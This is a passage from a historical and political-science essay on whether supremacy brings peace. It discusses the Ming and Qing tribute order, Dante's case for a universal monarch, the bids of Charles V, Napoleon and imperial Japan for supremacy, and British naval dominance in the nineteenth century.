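By Kang's own count, the Ming had 278 violent incidents with outsiders in 276 years, 192 of them with steppe peoples. Alastair Iain Johnston studied Chinese military classics and Ming debates about the Mongols in *Cultural Realism* (1995). He found that officials talked about virtue but generally assumed that force was the best answer to an enemy, and that they favoured attack when they felt strong. In *Harmony and War* (2011), Wang found much the same in the Ming and the earlier Song dynasty. The Song attacked the Liao empire to their north while they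 thought they could win, and after 1005 they paid it silver and silk every year. Chinese courts often tried to present such payments as part of the tribute system, as the China Research Center points out, so official records can make China look dominant when it was paying for peace.

Kang has always acknowledged the frontier fighting. In Rorotoko he writes of "plenty of violence" there, which he attributes to the steppe peoples' different political structures and their resistance to Confucian ideas. But this explanation comes close to defining the order as the countries that accepted it, and then finding that those countries were at peace. *The Strange Journey of the Tributary System* adds that Mongols and Tibetans had their own rules for dealing with other powers, which histories centred on tribute to China tend to leave out. Turchin, who reviews Kang's book favourably in *Pax Sinica*, thinks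 that pressure from the steppe frontier produced one Chinese empire after another. If so, the dominance that kept Korea at peace was a result of the fighting in the north.

Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005) describes the worst of that fighting, the Qing destruction of the Dzungars, western Mongols whose empire covered what is now northern Xinjiang and some surrounding land. They don't fit the idea of stateless nomads, since they farmed, negotiated with Russia and cast cannon with the help of a Swedish prisoner. The Qing fought them on and off from 1690. In 1755 the emperor Qianlong used a succession struggle to conquer them, and when his former ally Amursana rebelled, he ordered his generals to kill the Dzungars' men of fighting age. Wei Yuan, a nineteenth-century Chinese historian, estimated that smallpox killed 40 per cent of the Dzungars, Qing troops killed 30 per cent and 20 per cent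 fled. Perdue considers the killing a deliberate policy of extermination.

Powell's model allows for a war like the Qing destruction of the Dzungars, fought to end the cost of deterring a rival. That war also brought a kind of peace. Kang's data include 52 incidents with steppe peoples under the Qing, compared with 192 under the Ming, partly because the Qing had allied with some Mongols and destroyed others.

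### Why Korea and Vietnam escaped

Kang and his co-authors attribute the peace among the four countries to shared culture. Vietnam and Korea both organised their governments around six ministries on the Chinese model, and Vietnamese envoys to Beijing sincerely believed they belonged to the same civilisation as China. But Vietnam had already borrowed heavily from China when Yongle annexed it, so shared culture did not protect it then. Hui also argues that Chinese-style bureaucracy made Vietnam and Korea better at raising armies to resist China, and helped Vietnam conquer Champa.

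China's limited demands are a better explanation, because war and peace in Vietnam followed changes in those demands. Yongle's attempt to take territory led to twenty years of war. His successors wanted only acknowledgement, and no Chinese army fought a major campaign in Vietnam again until 1788. Even Vietnamese rulers who had beaten China were willing to give acknowledgement. After routing the Qing army in 1789, the rebel leader Nguyễn Huệ quickly sent apologies and tribute. Tribute also helped the rulers on both sides at home. A foreign king's homage supported the emperor's claim to the Mandate of Heaven, and investiture helped the king against his rivals. The historian Song Nianshen credits the political scientist Zhou Fangyin with a similar account, which treats tribute as a rational political bargain rather than a cultural habit.

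The threat of force still backed the bargain. In 1540 the Ming gathered 100,000 men on the border during a dispute over who was Vietnam's rightful ruler. Mạc Đăng Dung, who had seized power there, crawled bareheaded across the border with forty of his officials and gave up a little land. The episode counts as peace because there was no battle.

Hui thinks China limited its demands because it had learned how damaging attempts at conquest could be. Chinese armies had lost in Vietnam under the Song and the Mongols as well as the Ming, and earlier campaigns in Korea had helped to bring down the Sui dynasty in the seventh century. In neighbouring Yunnan, no local kingdom could resist for long after the Mongol conquest, and the Ming absorbed the region. If she is right, the neighbours owed their safety partly to their own strength, which is closer to the balance-of-power view than to peace through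 dominance. Korea after 1637 doesn't fit her account so well. The Manchus had beaten it quickly and could probably have taken much more, yet they left its king on his throne and settled for tribute and hostages.

Both sides in this debate have received outside funding. A South Korean education ministry programme paid for the Vietnam study, and Hui's funders include the Minerva Initiative, a US Defense Department research programme.

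The order broke down under outside pressure. Britain defeated China in the Opium War, France took Vietnam in the 1880s, and Japan, which later claimed to lead Asia, went to war with China over Korea in 1894.

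## Charles V, Napoleon and imperial Japan: bids for supremacy that ended in war

The poet Dante Alighieri argued for a supremacy that nobody held, whereas Cerialis and the Ming emperors had defended existing ones. His argument in *Monarchia*, which he probably wrote in the 1310s, relied mostly on general premises about justice and desire. He also had a personal interest in its conclusion. Florence had exiled him in 1302, and he hoped that the emperor Henry VII, who entered Italy with an army in 1310, would end the feuds that kept him from going home.

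### Dante's universal judge

In the first book, which Project Gutenberg has in English, Dante reasons like this:

1. Humanity's proper work is to use its whole capacity for understanding. People do this best in calm, so universal peace is the greatest of the blessings that people can arrange for themselves.
2. Wherever many things serve one end, one of them must govern the rest. A household has a father, a village a head man and a kingdom a king, so humanity as a whole needs a single ruler, whom Dante calls the Monarch.
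3. Any two princes may quarrel, and equals cannot judge each other. They need a third prince with wider authority. If he also has an equal, the same problem returns, so the chain has to end with a judge who has none.
4. Desire corrupts judges. The king of Castile can covet Aragon, because it lies next door, but the Monarch "has nothing to desire", since his lands end only at the ocean.
5. The Monarch also has the power to give everyone their due, and he will love his subjects more than local princes do, because all of them are his.

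Maloyed and Sullivan (2017) trace the idea about desire to the *Convivio*, an earlier work in which Dante suggested that a monarch who possessed everything would be unlikely to make war on other kingdoms.

Dante's argument about quarrelling princes is the best of these, and it came almost seven centuries before Fearon's missing sheriff. But two princes can also accept an arbitrator who rules neither of them. In 1298 the kings of France and England let Pope Boniface VIII settle a dispute between them, on condition that he acted as a private person. So princes may need a judge for their disputes, but not a ruler of the world. Dante also provides no judge for a quarrel between the Monarch and his own subjects.

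The argument about desire works only if rulers want nothing but land. A ruler who owned all of it could still want glory, religious conformity or a throne for his son, and he would have more to lose than anyone else. Rome's generals fought one another for the throne. In a later chapter, Dante weakens his claim, writing that the Monarch can have no occasion for greed, "or rather less occasion than any other men". This is easier to believe, but it doesn't prove what he needs, because a slightly less greedy judge with unlimited power could do more harm than a greedy one whom his neighbours can resist.

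Dante also writes that "if he be really a Monarch he cannot have enemies". This is true by definition, because a ruler who has enemies isn't yet the Monarch, so none of the promised benefits arrive until the last rival has submitted. Until then, on Dante's own reasoning, a conquering king always has another kingdom to covet. Dante's second book defends Rome's conquests by arguing that God awarded it the world, as in a trial by combat, and that victory therefore proved its right. Any later conqueror who won could make the same argument.

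### Gattinara and the wars of Charles V

Charles of Habsburg inherited Spain, its Italian kingdoms and American conquests, the Netherlands, and a claim to Austria. In June 1519 the German princes elected him Holy Roman Emperor. Two weeks later his chancellor, Mercurino Gattinara, told him that God had raised him above all Christian kings and put him on the road to a monarchy that would bring the whole world under one shepherd. Gattinara had first sought Charles's attention three years earlier, with a treatise about a dream in which Charles made Christianity triumph everywhere and brought peace.

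In March 1527 Gattinara wrote to Erasmus, the most famous scholar in Europe, that he had come across Dante's *Monarchia* and liked its author's talent. He had heard that people who wanted sole power had suppressed the book. He asked Erasmus to correct the copyists' errors and pass it to a printer if he thought it deserved publication, adding that this would be in the emperor's interest. Erasmus never did. In *The Education of a Christian Prince*, which he had written for the young Charles in 1516, he had advised rulers to improve their kingdoms rather than enlarge them.

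The historian Rebecca Ard Boone has studied how Gattinara joined this ideal to policy. *Empire and Medieval Simulacrum* (2011) describes how he borrowed from Dante and the jurist Bartolus, and claimed messianic status for Charles and supernatural powers for himself. Her chapter *Mercurino di Gattinara (1465–1530)* (2017) discusses his call for peace, justice and religious reform alongside his overriding practical goal, the military conquest of Italy. An imperial fleet was sailing to Italy when he finished his autobiography in 1529, and Boone's *Introduction* to that work describes the expedition as "the stepping stone to world domination and universal peace". Gattinara's own estates were in Piedmont, next to the duchy of Milan, which Charles and the king of France were fighting over.

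That king, Francis I, was almost surrounded by Charles's lands. They went to war in 1521, and in February 1525 Charles's army captured Francis at Pavia. To get out of prison, Francis signed the Treaty of Madrid, giving up Burgundy and his claims in Italy. Gattinara refused to put his seal on it because he expected Francis to break it, and Francis did so as soon as he was home. This is Powell's commitment problem again, since Charles could not make Francis keep the treaty after releasing him.

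Charles's victory also turned allies against him. In May 1526 France, the pope, Venice, Florence and the duke of Milan formed the League of Cognac against him. Venice had been his ally, and the duke owed his throne to imperial troops. Henry VIII of England had fought on Charles's side until 1525 and declared war on him in 1528. In 1527 Charles's unpaid soldiers sacked Rome. Francis later allied with the Ottoman sultan, and in 1543 a French and Ottoman fleet attacked Nice together. Charles lost another ally after he beat the German Protestants in 1547. Maurice of Saxony, who had helped him win, joined France and in 1552 nearly captured him at Innsbruck. Charles gave up his thrones a few years later and divided his lands between his son and his brother. In 1565 a Spanish agent in Italy, whom Boone quotes, wrote that the old arrangement of separate rulers had been better for the kingdoms, "although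 not for the authority and greatness of the kings".

Gattinara's ideal did not cause all this fighting. French kings had been invading Italy since 1494 to press their own claims, and the German princes had religious reasons to resist Charles. It's also doubtful that Charles shared the ideal. He told the pope in 1536 that he did not want to be monarch of the world, and Gattinara kept revising what he meant by universal monarchy. But Charles's neighbours had to judge him by what he could do to them, and they allied against him most readily just after his victories.

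### Kant's objection

Immanuel Kant answered this kind of argument in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He agreed with Dante about the problem. In the essay's First Supplement, he calls the existence of separate neighbouring states a condition of war, unless a federation prevents them from fighting, but he still prefers it to merging them under one superior power. Laws lose force as a government's territory grows, he argues, so a universal monarchy becomes a "soulless despotism" that stifles the seeds of good and then collapses into anarchy, returning the world to war.

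Kant adds that every state, or its ruler, wants to achieve lasting peace by ruling the whole world, if possible. If he is right, a ruler's sincere wish for universal peace under his own command is no evidence that he is fit to command, because his rivals have the same wish.

Dante wants to cure one man of selfishness by giving him everything. Kant instead thinks that even "a race of devils" could organise a state, if they were intelligent, by setting their selfish aims against each other so that none prevails. He hoped that peace among states would similarly rest on a balance between lively competitors. He thought despotism produces peace only by weakening everyone, "in the burial ground of freedom".

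Kant's claim about size is empirical, and he offers no evidence for it there. Rome in the third century fits it fairly well, because armies far from the emperor kept making emperors of their own, but China fits it badly. The Ming and Qing governed more people than lived in all of Europe, and each dynasty lasted more than two and a half centuries. Kant's alternative also has a drawback, which he partly admits. He thought differences of language and religion keep states from merging but also lead to mutual hatred and provide pretexts for war. He expected trade and growing agreement on principles to overcome this. He published the essay during the wars of the French Revolution, and the fighting continued for another twenty years.

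### Napoleon on St Helena

Napoleon came much closer than Charles to ruling Europe. By 1810 he had annexed Holland, Rome and the German coast, and his relatives or clients ruled Spain, Naples, Westphalia and Warsaw. After his final defeat in 1815 the British held him on the island of St Helena. Emmanuel de Las Cases, a former official of his court, wrote down his conversation there and published it in 1823.

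In the entry for 24 August 1816 (Project Gutenberg edition), Napoleon said that a peace concluded at Moscow in 1812 would have ended his wars for good. He would then have held his own congress of sovereigns and formed his own "Holy Alliance". He accused the victors of stealing both the name and the plan. Europe would have had one legal code, one court of appeal and one system of money, weights and measures, so that a traveller would be at home everywhere. Each ruler would have cut his army down to a personal guard. Napoleon would have declared all borders permanent, treated only defensive wars as legitimate, and given up his dictatorship. Paris would have been "the capital of the world". He ended by calling these plans his reveries.

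That November Napoleon described a further plan, which Open Book Publishers' *Political Hegemony and European Union* reproduces. He had meant to unite the scattered French, Spaniards, Italians and Germans into one nation each. After that, he said, Europe might have tried something like the American Congress.

Napoleon had strong reasons to say this. He was a prisoner, his son might still have inherited a throne, and he knew that Las Cases was writing for the public. His nephew, the future Napoleon III, later used the same picture of a liberal, peace-loving emperor in his own rise to power. Napoleon had made a version of the claim before St Helena, but only after his first defeat. In April 1815, during the Hundred Days and in need of support, he announced in the preamble to a new constitution that he had always aimed at a great European federation.

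Napoleon's record is better evidence than his own account, because he had several chances to carry out the plan he described. In 1807 he beat Russia and made peace with Tsar Alexander at Tilsit, which left him without an enemy on the continent. Within months he sent an army into Portugal, and in 1808 he put his brother on the Spanish throne, starting a war that lasted until 1814. He controlled most of Italy by 1808 but kept it divided into three parts. He did take Moscow, and waited there five weeks for Alexander to negotiate, but Alexander never answered. He carried out part of the plan by introducing his civil code in much of Italy, Germany and the Low Countries. But nothing suggests that one more victory would have satisfied him, and even in his own account he would have dictated the terms to Alexander.

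Historians' estimates of the number killed in the wars of 1803 to 1815 mostly range from about 3.5 million to 6 or 7 million, including civilians. The figure in Charles Esdaile's *Napoleon's Wars* (2007) is near the top of that range. The count for French soldiers is more reliable because the army kept registers, which the demographer Jacques Houdaille used to estimate about 900,000 deaths. Disease killed far more soldiers than battle did.

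Napoleon also told Las Cases why his plans failed. In another volume on Project Gutenberg, he says his reign was "necessary for the balance and repose of Europe", but that "kings and people both feared me". He thought they were wrong to fear him, and that he had come back from his first exile a changed man. They could not check this, and they had seen what he did when nobody could stop him. *The Life of Napoleon I*, by John Holland Rose, describes how his high-handed treatment of Italy, Holland, Switzerland and Germany had turned Russia, Sweden and Austria against him before the war of 1805. At first they resented him in secret. The Swedish ambassador in Vienna said Austria's policy was based on fear of French power and hope for French favours.

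Benjamin Constant, a liberal writer whom Napoleon had driven out of politics, turned this into a general rule in 1813. He wrote that a nation that aimed at such an empire would be in more danger than the weakest tribe, because it would become "the object of universal horror". Pagden (2005), in *Empire, liberalism & the quest for perpetual peace*, notes that Constant confidently expected public opinion to reject empire from then on. Instead, the new European nations competed for colonies with popular support. Constant also abandoned his own opposition to Napoleon and drafted the constitution of April 1815 for him.

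### Japan's "proper place"

On 27 September 1940 Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact in Berlin. They called it "the condition precedent of any lasting peace" that every nation receive "its own proper place", in the Japanese foreign ministry's translation, printed in the Department of State Bulletin's *Statement by the Secretary of State, September 27, 1940*. Under the articles, which ibiblio's *Tripartite Alliance Pact* (1940) gives as Japan promulgated them, the signatories would decide those places. Japan recognised German and Italian leadership in Europe, and they recognised Japanese leadership in "Greater East Asia". Each promised to help if a country outside the existing wars attacked one of them. The United States was the only country likely to do so, and the Associated Press report in the Reading Eagle's *Japan Signs New Pact with Axis* (1940) called the treaty an implicit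 warning to it.

Japan had been fighting to conquer China since 1937. In November 1940 it signed a declaration in Nanjing with two governments it had set up on Chinese soil. All three promised to respect each other's sovereignty and to create "the mainstay of a permanent peace in East Asia", as the State Department's *Joint Declaration* (1940) records. Three years earlier, Japanese soldiers had killed tens of thousands of prisoners and civilians in Nanjing, or as many as 300,000 by the Chinese government's count.

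The warning to the United States did not work. Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered that the pact only made public a relationship that Washington had long taken into account. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the Americans, the British and the Dutch cut off Japan's oil. Japan's navy had enough oil for about two years, while American shipyards were building a much larger fleet. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared Japan to a patient who might die in surgery but would certainly die without it. Following this logic of preventive war, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Britain's Asian colonies in December. Four days later the Axis powers agreed to continue together a war that "has been imposed on them", in the words of the New York Times' *Germany, Italy, and Japan Sign New Pact Barring a Separate Peace* (1941).

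Japan told the peoples it conquered that it had come to free them. An illustrated booklet, introduced in Orr's *A 1942 Declaration for Greater East Asian Co-operation* (2008), taught this to readers in the colonies and occupied territories. Its pictures of children from many countries presented Asians as united under Japanese leadership against Western imperialism. In November 1943 Prime Minister Tojo Hideki welcomed leaders from China, Thailand, Manchukuo, the Philippines and Burma to Tokyo. According to Contemporary Japan's *Proceedings of the Assembly of the Greater East Asiatic Nations* (1943), he told them that when Britain and America spoke of world peace, they meant only the preservation of their own world order. This was a fair criticism of self-serving talk of peace, but he then said that Japan was fighting so that "permanent peace might be established in East Asia". The delegates'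 joint declaration committed them to respect one another's sovereignty and independence (WW2DB, *Joint Declaration of the Greater East Asia Conference*, 1943).

Five months before the conference, Japan's leaders had secretly decided to keep Malaya, Sumatra, Java, Borneo and Celebes as Japanese territory, for their raw materials. They invited no delegates to the conference from Korea or Taiwan, which Japan already ruled. A government study finished that July, *An Investigation of Global Policy with the Yamato Race as Nucleus*, placed the Japanese permanently above the other peoples of Asia. So "proper place" meant a rank that Japan would assign. The occupiers drafted Javanese peasants to work on railways and airfields, where many of them died, and forced women from Korea, China and elsewhere into military brothels. In Singapore, the Japanese army shot thousands of Chinese men within weeks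 of taking the city.

Estimates of the deaths are very rough:

| Place | Estimated deaths in the war |
|---|---|
| China | 14 to 20 million |
| Dutch East Indies | 2.4 to 4 million |
| Vietnam, in the famine of 1944–45 | 0.4 to 2 million |
| Philippines | 0.5 to 1 million |
| Japan | about 3 million |

These add up to about 20 to 30 million deaths, not counting Burma, Malaya, Korea, the Pacific islands or the Allied forces. The range for China comes from the historian Rana Mitter's *Forgotten Ally* (2013). Japanese forces did not kill all of these people. In 1938 Chiang Kai-shek's army broke the Yellow River dikes to slow the invaders, and hundreds of thousands of Chinese drowned or starved. Tojo blamed Britain for the famine then under way in Bengal. British policy did make it worse, but so did Japan's conquest of Burma, which had cut off Bengal's rice imports.

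Some Asians had good reason to listen to Japan at first, because they lived under European empires and Japan did break those empires' hold. Ba Maw, who led Burma under the occupation and spoke in Tokyo, later gave Japan more credit than any other nation for freeing Asia, though he condemned the arrogance of its soldiers. Aung San, whom the Japanese had trained, led Burma's army over to the British side in March 1945, before Japan surrendered.

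Three weeks after the Tokyo conference, Roosevelt, Churchill and Chiang Kai-shek met in Cairo. In *The Cairo Declaration* (1943, "The World and Japan" Database), they promised "unrelenting pressure" on Japan. They also said they coveted no gain for themselves, a quality Dante required in a judge, though Churchill meant to get Britain's Asian colonies back.

### Why bids for supremacy provoke coalitions

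Charles, Napoleon and Japan all frightened states that had little else in common into fighting on the same side. Catholic France allied with the Ottoman sultan against Charles, and the United States fought Japan alongside the British Empire and later the Soviet Union. An example shows why. Suppose A has four armies, and B, C and D have two each. Together the three have six and can beat A. But if A conquers B and takes over its armies, A has six, and C and D have four between them. C may dislike B and have no quarrel with A, but it does better to fight beside B now than to face A later. This is the same motive as in Powell's preventive war, but shared by several states.

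When a coalition forms against a power seeking supremacy, that power has a reason to attack early, before its enemies are ready. Japan's leaders reasoned this way in 1941. An attempt to end war by becoming unbeatable can therefore cause a larger war, even if the ruler wants peace. But Charles V, Napoleon and Japan had all seized territory before the main coalitions against them formed, so it's hard to separate fear of their supremacy from anger at particular conquests.

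Coalitions also form slowly and sometimes fail. Each of B, C and D would prefer the others to do the fighting, and A can buy them off one at a time. Prussia and Austria both sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia in 1812. They turned on him only in 1813, after he had lost most of his army there, and even then the allies offered to leave him on the throne of a France larger than it had been under the kings. In China the state of Qin divided its rivals, beat them in turn and united the country in 221 BC. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth, Kang, Hui and others, examined eight such systems of states over more than two thousand years and found no general tendency for states to combine in time to stop a hegemon. So the threat of a coalition makes a bid for supremacy dangerous but doesn't doom it. People who cite the hegemonies that kept the peace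 usually leave out the bids that failed.

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson found that, in Europe since 1495, the great powers were much more likely to ally against the leading land power when it held a third or more of their total military strength. They rarely allied against the leading sea power, which had a small army and could not easily invade them.

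## Britain in the nineteenth century

Britain was the leading sea power for a century after Napoleon, and no coalition went to war to bring it down. The closest case was during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when diplomats heard that Russia, France and Germany had discussed acting together against it. Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office clerk who had grown up in Germany, explained why he thought other countries tolerated British supremacy in *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (Crowe, 1907). The memorandum was a long warning about Berlin, and Crowe wanted it to persuade ministers to stop making concessions to Germany. But he wrote it in secret for his own government, so it is better evidence of what he believed than a public speech would be.

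### Crowe's condition

Crowe argued that an island state with colonies all over the world cannot survive without the strongest navy. But such a navy makes its owner "the neighbour of every country accessible by sea", so other states will naturally fear that state and may combine to overthrow it. Britain could avoid this danger only if its policy agreed with "the general desires and ideals common to all mankind" and served the vital interests of as many nations as possible. He wrote that nations want independence most, and after that the freedom to trade. Britain therefore had to keep its own markets open and oppose any country that threatened the independence of others.

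In Organski's theory, weaker states do not challenge the dominant power because they would lose a war, whereas in Crowe's they hold back because they have more to fear from another state. British supremacy at sea therefore depended on a balance of power on land, and Crowe wrote that a weak Germany would not suit Britain, because France and Russia might then dominate Europe.

Crowe did not think other states would tolerate German supremacy as they had tolerated Britain's. He called it "incompatible with the existence of the British Empire", and said that if one state had both the greatest army and the greatest navy, the world would have to combine against it. Levy and Thompson's findings about land and sea powers support this distinction.

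His next step is harder to defend. He suggested that Germany was either deliberately aiming at hegemony or pursuing trade and influence without any such plan. He concluded that British ministers did not need to decide which was true, because a Germany that drifted into supremacy would be "as formidable a menace" as one that had planned it. German assurances might be false, or sincere but impossible to keep. Yet while he judged Germany by what it might become able to do, he relied on Britain's intentions when he assured his readers that England "will never give Germany cause for legitimate offence".

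Lord Sanderson, who had run the Foreign Office until the year before, thought the memorandum unfair to Germany. If taking territory was immoral, he replied, Germany's sins since 1871 were "light in comparison to ours". He thought a foreigner who read British newspapers must see the empire as "some huge giant sprawling over the globe" that screamed whenever anyone came near.

### What Britain dominated

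In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the fleet should be at least equal to the navies of any two other countries. This rule became known as the two-power standard. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he said his predecessors had generally wanted the same. He also said the size of Britain's trade forced it to police the high seas "almost single-handed", and admitted that some foreigners were unfriendly, out of "jealousy of our prosperity and envy of our great colonial expansion".

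The motion in Hansard's *Naval Defence* was for £21.5 million to build the ships. Randal Cremer, a trade unionist who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, moved an amendment. According to Hansard, another member said in May that the new standard had "shocked" him. He argued that a more valuable fleet would lose value faster, so keeping up the standard would cost more every year. According to King's College London's *Facing the Vortex of Militarism*, the summary of a historian's talk, most Liberals opposed the bill, and recent studies have questioned whether Britain needed it.

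Hamilton later assured the House that other countries' building plans had not upset his calculations, and that by 1894 the navy would match any two others (Hansard, *British and Foreign Navies*). But France and Russia, the two likeliest opponents, raised their own naval spending, according to EBSCO's summary of the Act. Nobody at the time counted Germany as a serious rival at sea (Churchill Archives Centre, *German Naval Threat*). By November 1908 Germany was one, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, accepted that the standard meant 10 per cent more capital ships, the largest warships, than the next two powers combined (Hansard, 1908). In 1912 the government gave this up and aimed for a 60 per cent lead over Germany alone. The navy's annual cost rose from about £15 million in 1889 to about £50 million in 1914.

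Britain also led in trade, finance and colonies. Hamilton said that the shipping Britain had added in ten years nearly equalled the rest of the world's total steam tonnage. By 1914 British investors held about two-fifths of all foreign investment, and the empire covered roughly a quarter of the world's land.

Britain never dominated the armies of continental Europe. In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark would not be fighting Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria attacked the next year, and Britain did not intervene because its navy could not stop them and it had no army to match theirs. In August 1914 Germany mobilised nearly four million men, while Britain sent about 100,000 to France. Without a large army, Britain was not a "pole" as Ikenberry and his colleagues define it.

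### What happened under the Pax Britannica

When late Victorians spoke of the Pax Britannica, they usually meant order inside the empire. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister for the colonies, said in a speech of 1897 that wherever "the great Pax Britannica has been enforced", life and property had become safer. He conceded that the conquests had cost lives, and said that nobody could end slavery and barbarism in Africa without force. (E. H. Carr, a British historian, later criticised the phrase as a dominant power's habit of mistaking its own interest for everybody's.)

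The best evidence for a wider British peace is that the great powers were at war less often than in earlier centuries. *The Past and Future of War* reports that they were at war in 95 per cent of years in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71 per cent in the eighteenth, and 29 per cent from 1815 to 1914.

| | For the claim | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Among Europe's great powers | No general war from 1815 to 1914 | The Crimean War (1853–56), and the wars of 1859, 1864, 1866 and 1870–71 |
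| At sea and overseas | The navy freed about 150,000 Africans from slave ships | The Opium Wars against China (1839–42 and 1856–60) |
| Inside the empire | Indian states stopped fighting one another | The conquest of those states, the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Boer War and many smaller colonial wars |

The campaign against the slave trade is the clearest case of Britain using its supremacy for other people's benefit. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, after British ships had carried some three million Africans across the Atlantic. From 1808 the navy kept a West Africa Squadron off the coast, which seized about 1,600 slave ships by 1860. About 1,600 of its sailors died, mostly of disease. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years.

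The squadron freed only about one in twenty of the Africans whom slavers shipped in that period. It needed treaties to search foreign ships, and the United States refused effective rights of search until 1862. The trade to Brazil, by then the largest, collapsed only after 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships and Brazil's government began to enforce its own ban. So British power helped to end the trade, partly by violating the sovereignty of a weaker state.

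Britain used the same power in China to protect opium smugglers. In 1839 Chinese officials confiscated and destroyed the opium that British merchants were smuggling into Canton. Britain sent a fleet, took Hong Kong and made China open more ports. Crowe argued that all nations wanted freedom to trade, but Chinese officials had not wanted the opium trade.

There was hardly any peace inside the empire, if peace means that the army was not fighting. Byron Farwell wrote in *Queen Victoria's Little Wars* (1972) that Victoria's soldiers were in action somewhere in every year of her reign (1837–1901). Estimates of Indian deaths in the rebellion of 1857 and the famine and disease that followed run as high as 800,000, though nobody counted the dead. In the Boer War the army burned farms and moved civilians into camps, where some 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and perhaps 20,000 black Africans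 died.

The timing of the wars between European great powers counts against the claim. All four such wars between 1815 and the First World War fell between 1854 and 1871, when Britain's industrial lead was near its greatest. Britain itself fought in one of them, the Crimean War, which killed half a million soldiers or more. No two of these powers then fought each other for 43 years, although Germany was overtaking Britain in manufacturing. If British strength had prevented war, the wars should have come later, as Britain's lead shrank.

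Britain's navy prevented a war with France in 1898. French and British expeditions met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and both governments claimed the territory. Crowe thought that years of British concessions had persuaded the French foreign minister that Britain would give way again. Britain did not, and France, whose fleet was much weaker, withdrew. Organski's theory predicts this outcome, but the dispute was over colonial territory that the French army could reach only by sea.

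### The Concert of Europe

Many historians credit the long peace after 1815 to the Concert of Europe, in which Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and later France consulted one another on disputes. The governments that had beaten Napoleon agreed to meet regularly. These meetings soon lapsed, partly because Britain refused to help put down revolutions abroad, but the powers still called conferences in a crisis and expected one another not to change Europe's borders alone.

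Belgium shows how the Concert worked. When the Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king in 1830, France might have annexed them, and the other powers might have fought to prevent it. Instead, a conference in London agreed that Belgium should be independent and neutral. The Dutch refused to leave Antwerp, so in 1832 a French army besieged the city, under limits set by the powers, while British and French ships blockaded the Dutch coast. Britain could not have done this alone, and a French army in Belgium would have alarmed everyone if the other powers had not agreed to it.

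The Concert of Europe explains the peace among the great powers from 1815 to 1853 better than British supremacy does, because it included the continental powers, whose armies Britain could not control. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that statesmen had learned from the Napoleonic wars to accept limits on their own ambitions. But he also thought the settlement depended on two dominant powers, Britain and Russia, which were strong enough to be safe and mostly left the states between them alone. In his account, British strength helped as long as Britain did not try to rule the continent. The Concert's peace also served governments, allowing Austria to crush a revolution in Naples in 1821 and France to do the same in Spain two years later.

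This explanation is less useful for the years after 1871, when conferences continued but Germany, the strongest continental power, managed much of the diplomacy. Crowe's own explanation for that period is that Bismarck, the German chancellor until 1890, kept the other powers at odds. He encouraged Britain to occupy Egypt to set it against France, and he urged Russia to expand in Central Asia, where it would run into Britain. This may have kept the peace in Europe, but it did so by moving the competition to Africa and Asia.

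### Testing British strength against the record of war

In *British Hegemony and Major Power War, 1815–1939* (1990), K. Edward Spiezio tested Gilpin's model statistically by comparing changes in Britain's relative power with the record of war among the major powers. Other scholars usually cite him as finding that these powers fought less when Britain was relatively stronger.

Cupitt, Whitlock and Whitlock (1993), in *British Hegemony and Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1815-1939*, studied the same years but counted disputes in which states threatened, displayed or used force, which gave them many more events than the few great wars. In their regressions, greater British economic and military capacity was associated with fewer disputes among the major powers, but only on some of their measures. They found no support for the phases of Gilpin's cycle. Another theory of long cycles had more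 support, but that result depended heavily on a single data point. Periods of world economic expansion seemed to bring more disputes.

These results weakly support the claim. Both studies cover only one hegemon, which rose and declined once. Its decline coincided with the rise of Germany, the fading of the Concert and two generations of faster armament, and a correlation cannot show which of these mattered. Both study periods also include the First World War and the troubled years after it, so the inverse relationship could hold even if British strength did nothing to prevent the wars of 1854 to 1871.

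Another difficulty is that nobody can measure power precisely. Moul, in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, considered a version of balance-of-power theory in which near-equality encourages war for this reason. Fearon's overconfident rivals would behave in this way. By the same logic, Britain's naval advantage could settle a quarrel like Fashoda, where everyone could count the ships, but do little about a quarrel between two large armies.

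### Why Germany did not trust it

German leaders had particular reasons to doubt that British supremacy was harmless. In the winter of 1899 to 1900, during the Boer War, the Royal Navy stopped three German mail steamers on suspicion of carrying supplies to the Boers, and found nothing to justify the suspicion. Even Sanderson thought that Britons would have called the same treatment intolerable. The outcry helped Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, get parliament to pass a law doubling the planned battle fleet. According to the law's preamble, Germany needed a fleet so strong that even the greatest sea power would risk its own position by attacking. Tirpitz also had an interest in stressing the British threat, since it justified his budget.

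Crowe would let Germany expand its trade, acquire coaling stations and build as large a fleet as it liked. But he wanted Britain to lay down two ships for every German one and to oppose Germany at the first sign of harm to British or allied interests, with Britain deciding what counted as harm. Since Britain's policy of balance meant siding against the strongest continental state, German leaders saw it as a policy against Germany, whatever Germany did. *The Past and Future of War* argues that rising powers are especially aggressive because they want recognition as great powers, and Crowe's terms offered Germany permanent second place at sea.

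Germany had given other countries good reason to fear it. In 1905 it threatened France over Morocco, partly to break up France's new friendship with Britain, but pushed the two countries closer together. Crowe cited a German historian, Hans Delbrück, who warned his countrymen that annexing territory would provoke the kind of coalition that had ruined Louis XIV and Napoleon.

Britain was still well ahead in the naval race in 1914, but its lead did not prevent war. That summer the German government most feared Russia, whose army would be much stronger within a few years. Germany's war plan aimed to beat France in weeks, before British sea power could have much effect. On 29 July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked Britain to stay neutral, and the foreign secretary refused. Six days later Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Britain and the other powers had guaranteed in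 1839, and Britain declared war. Some nine or ten million soldiers died in the war, far more than in all the wars between European great powers since 1815 combined.

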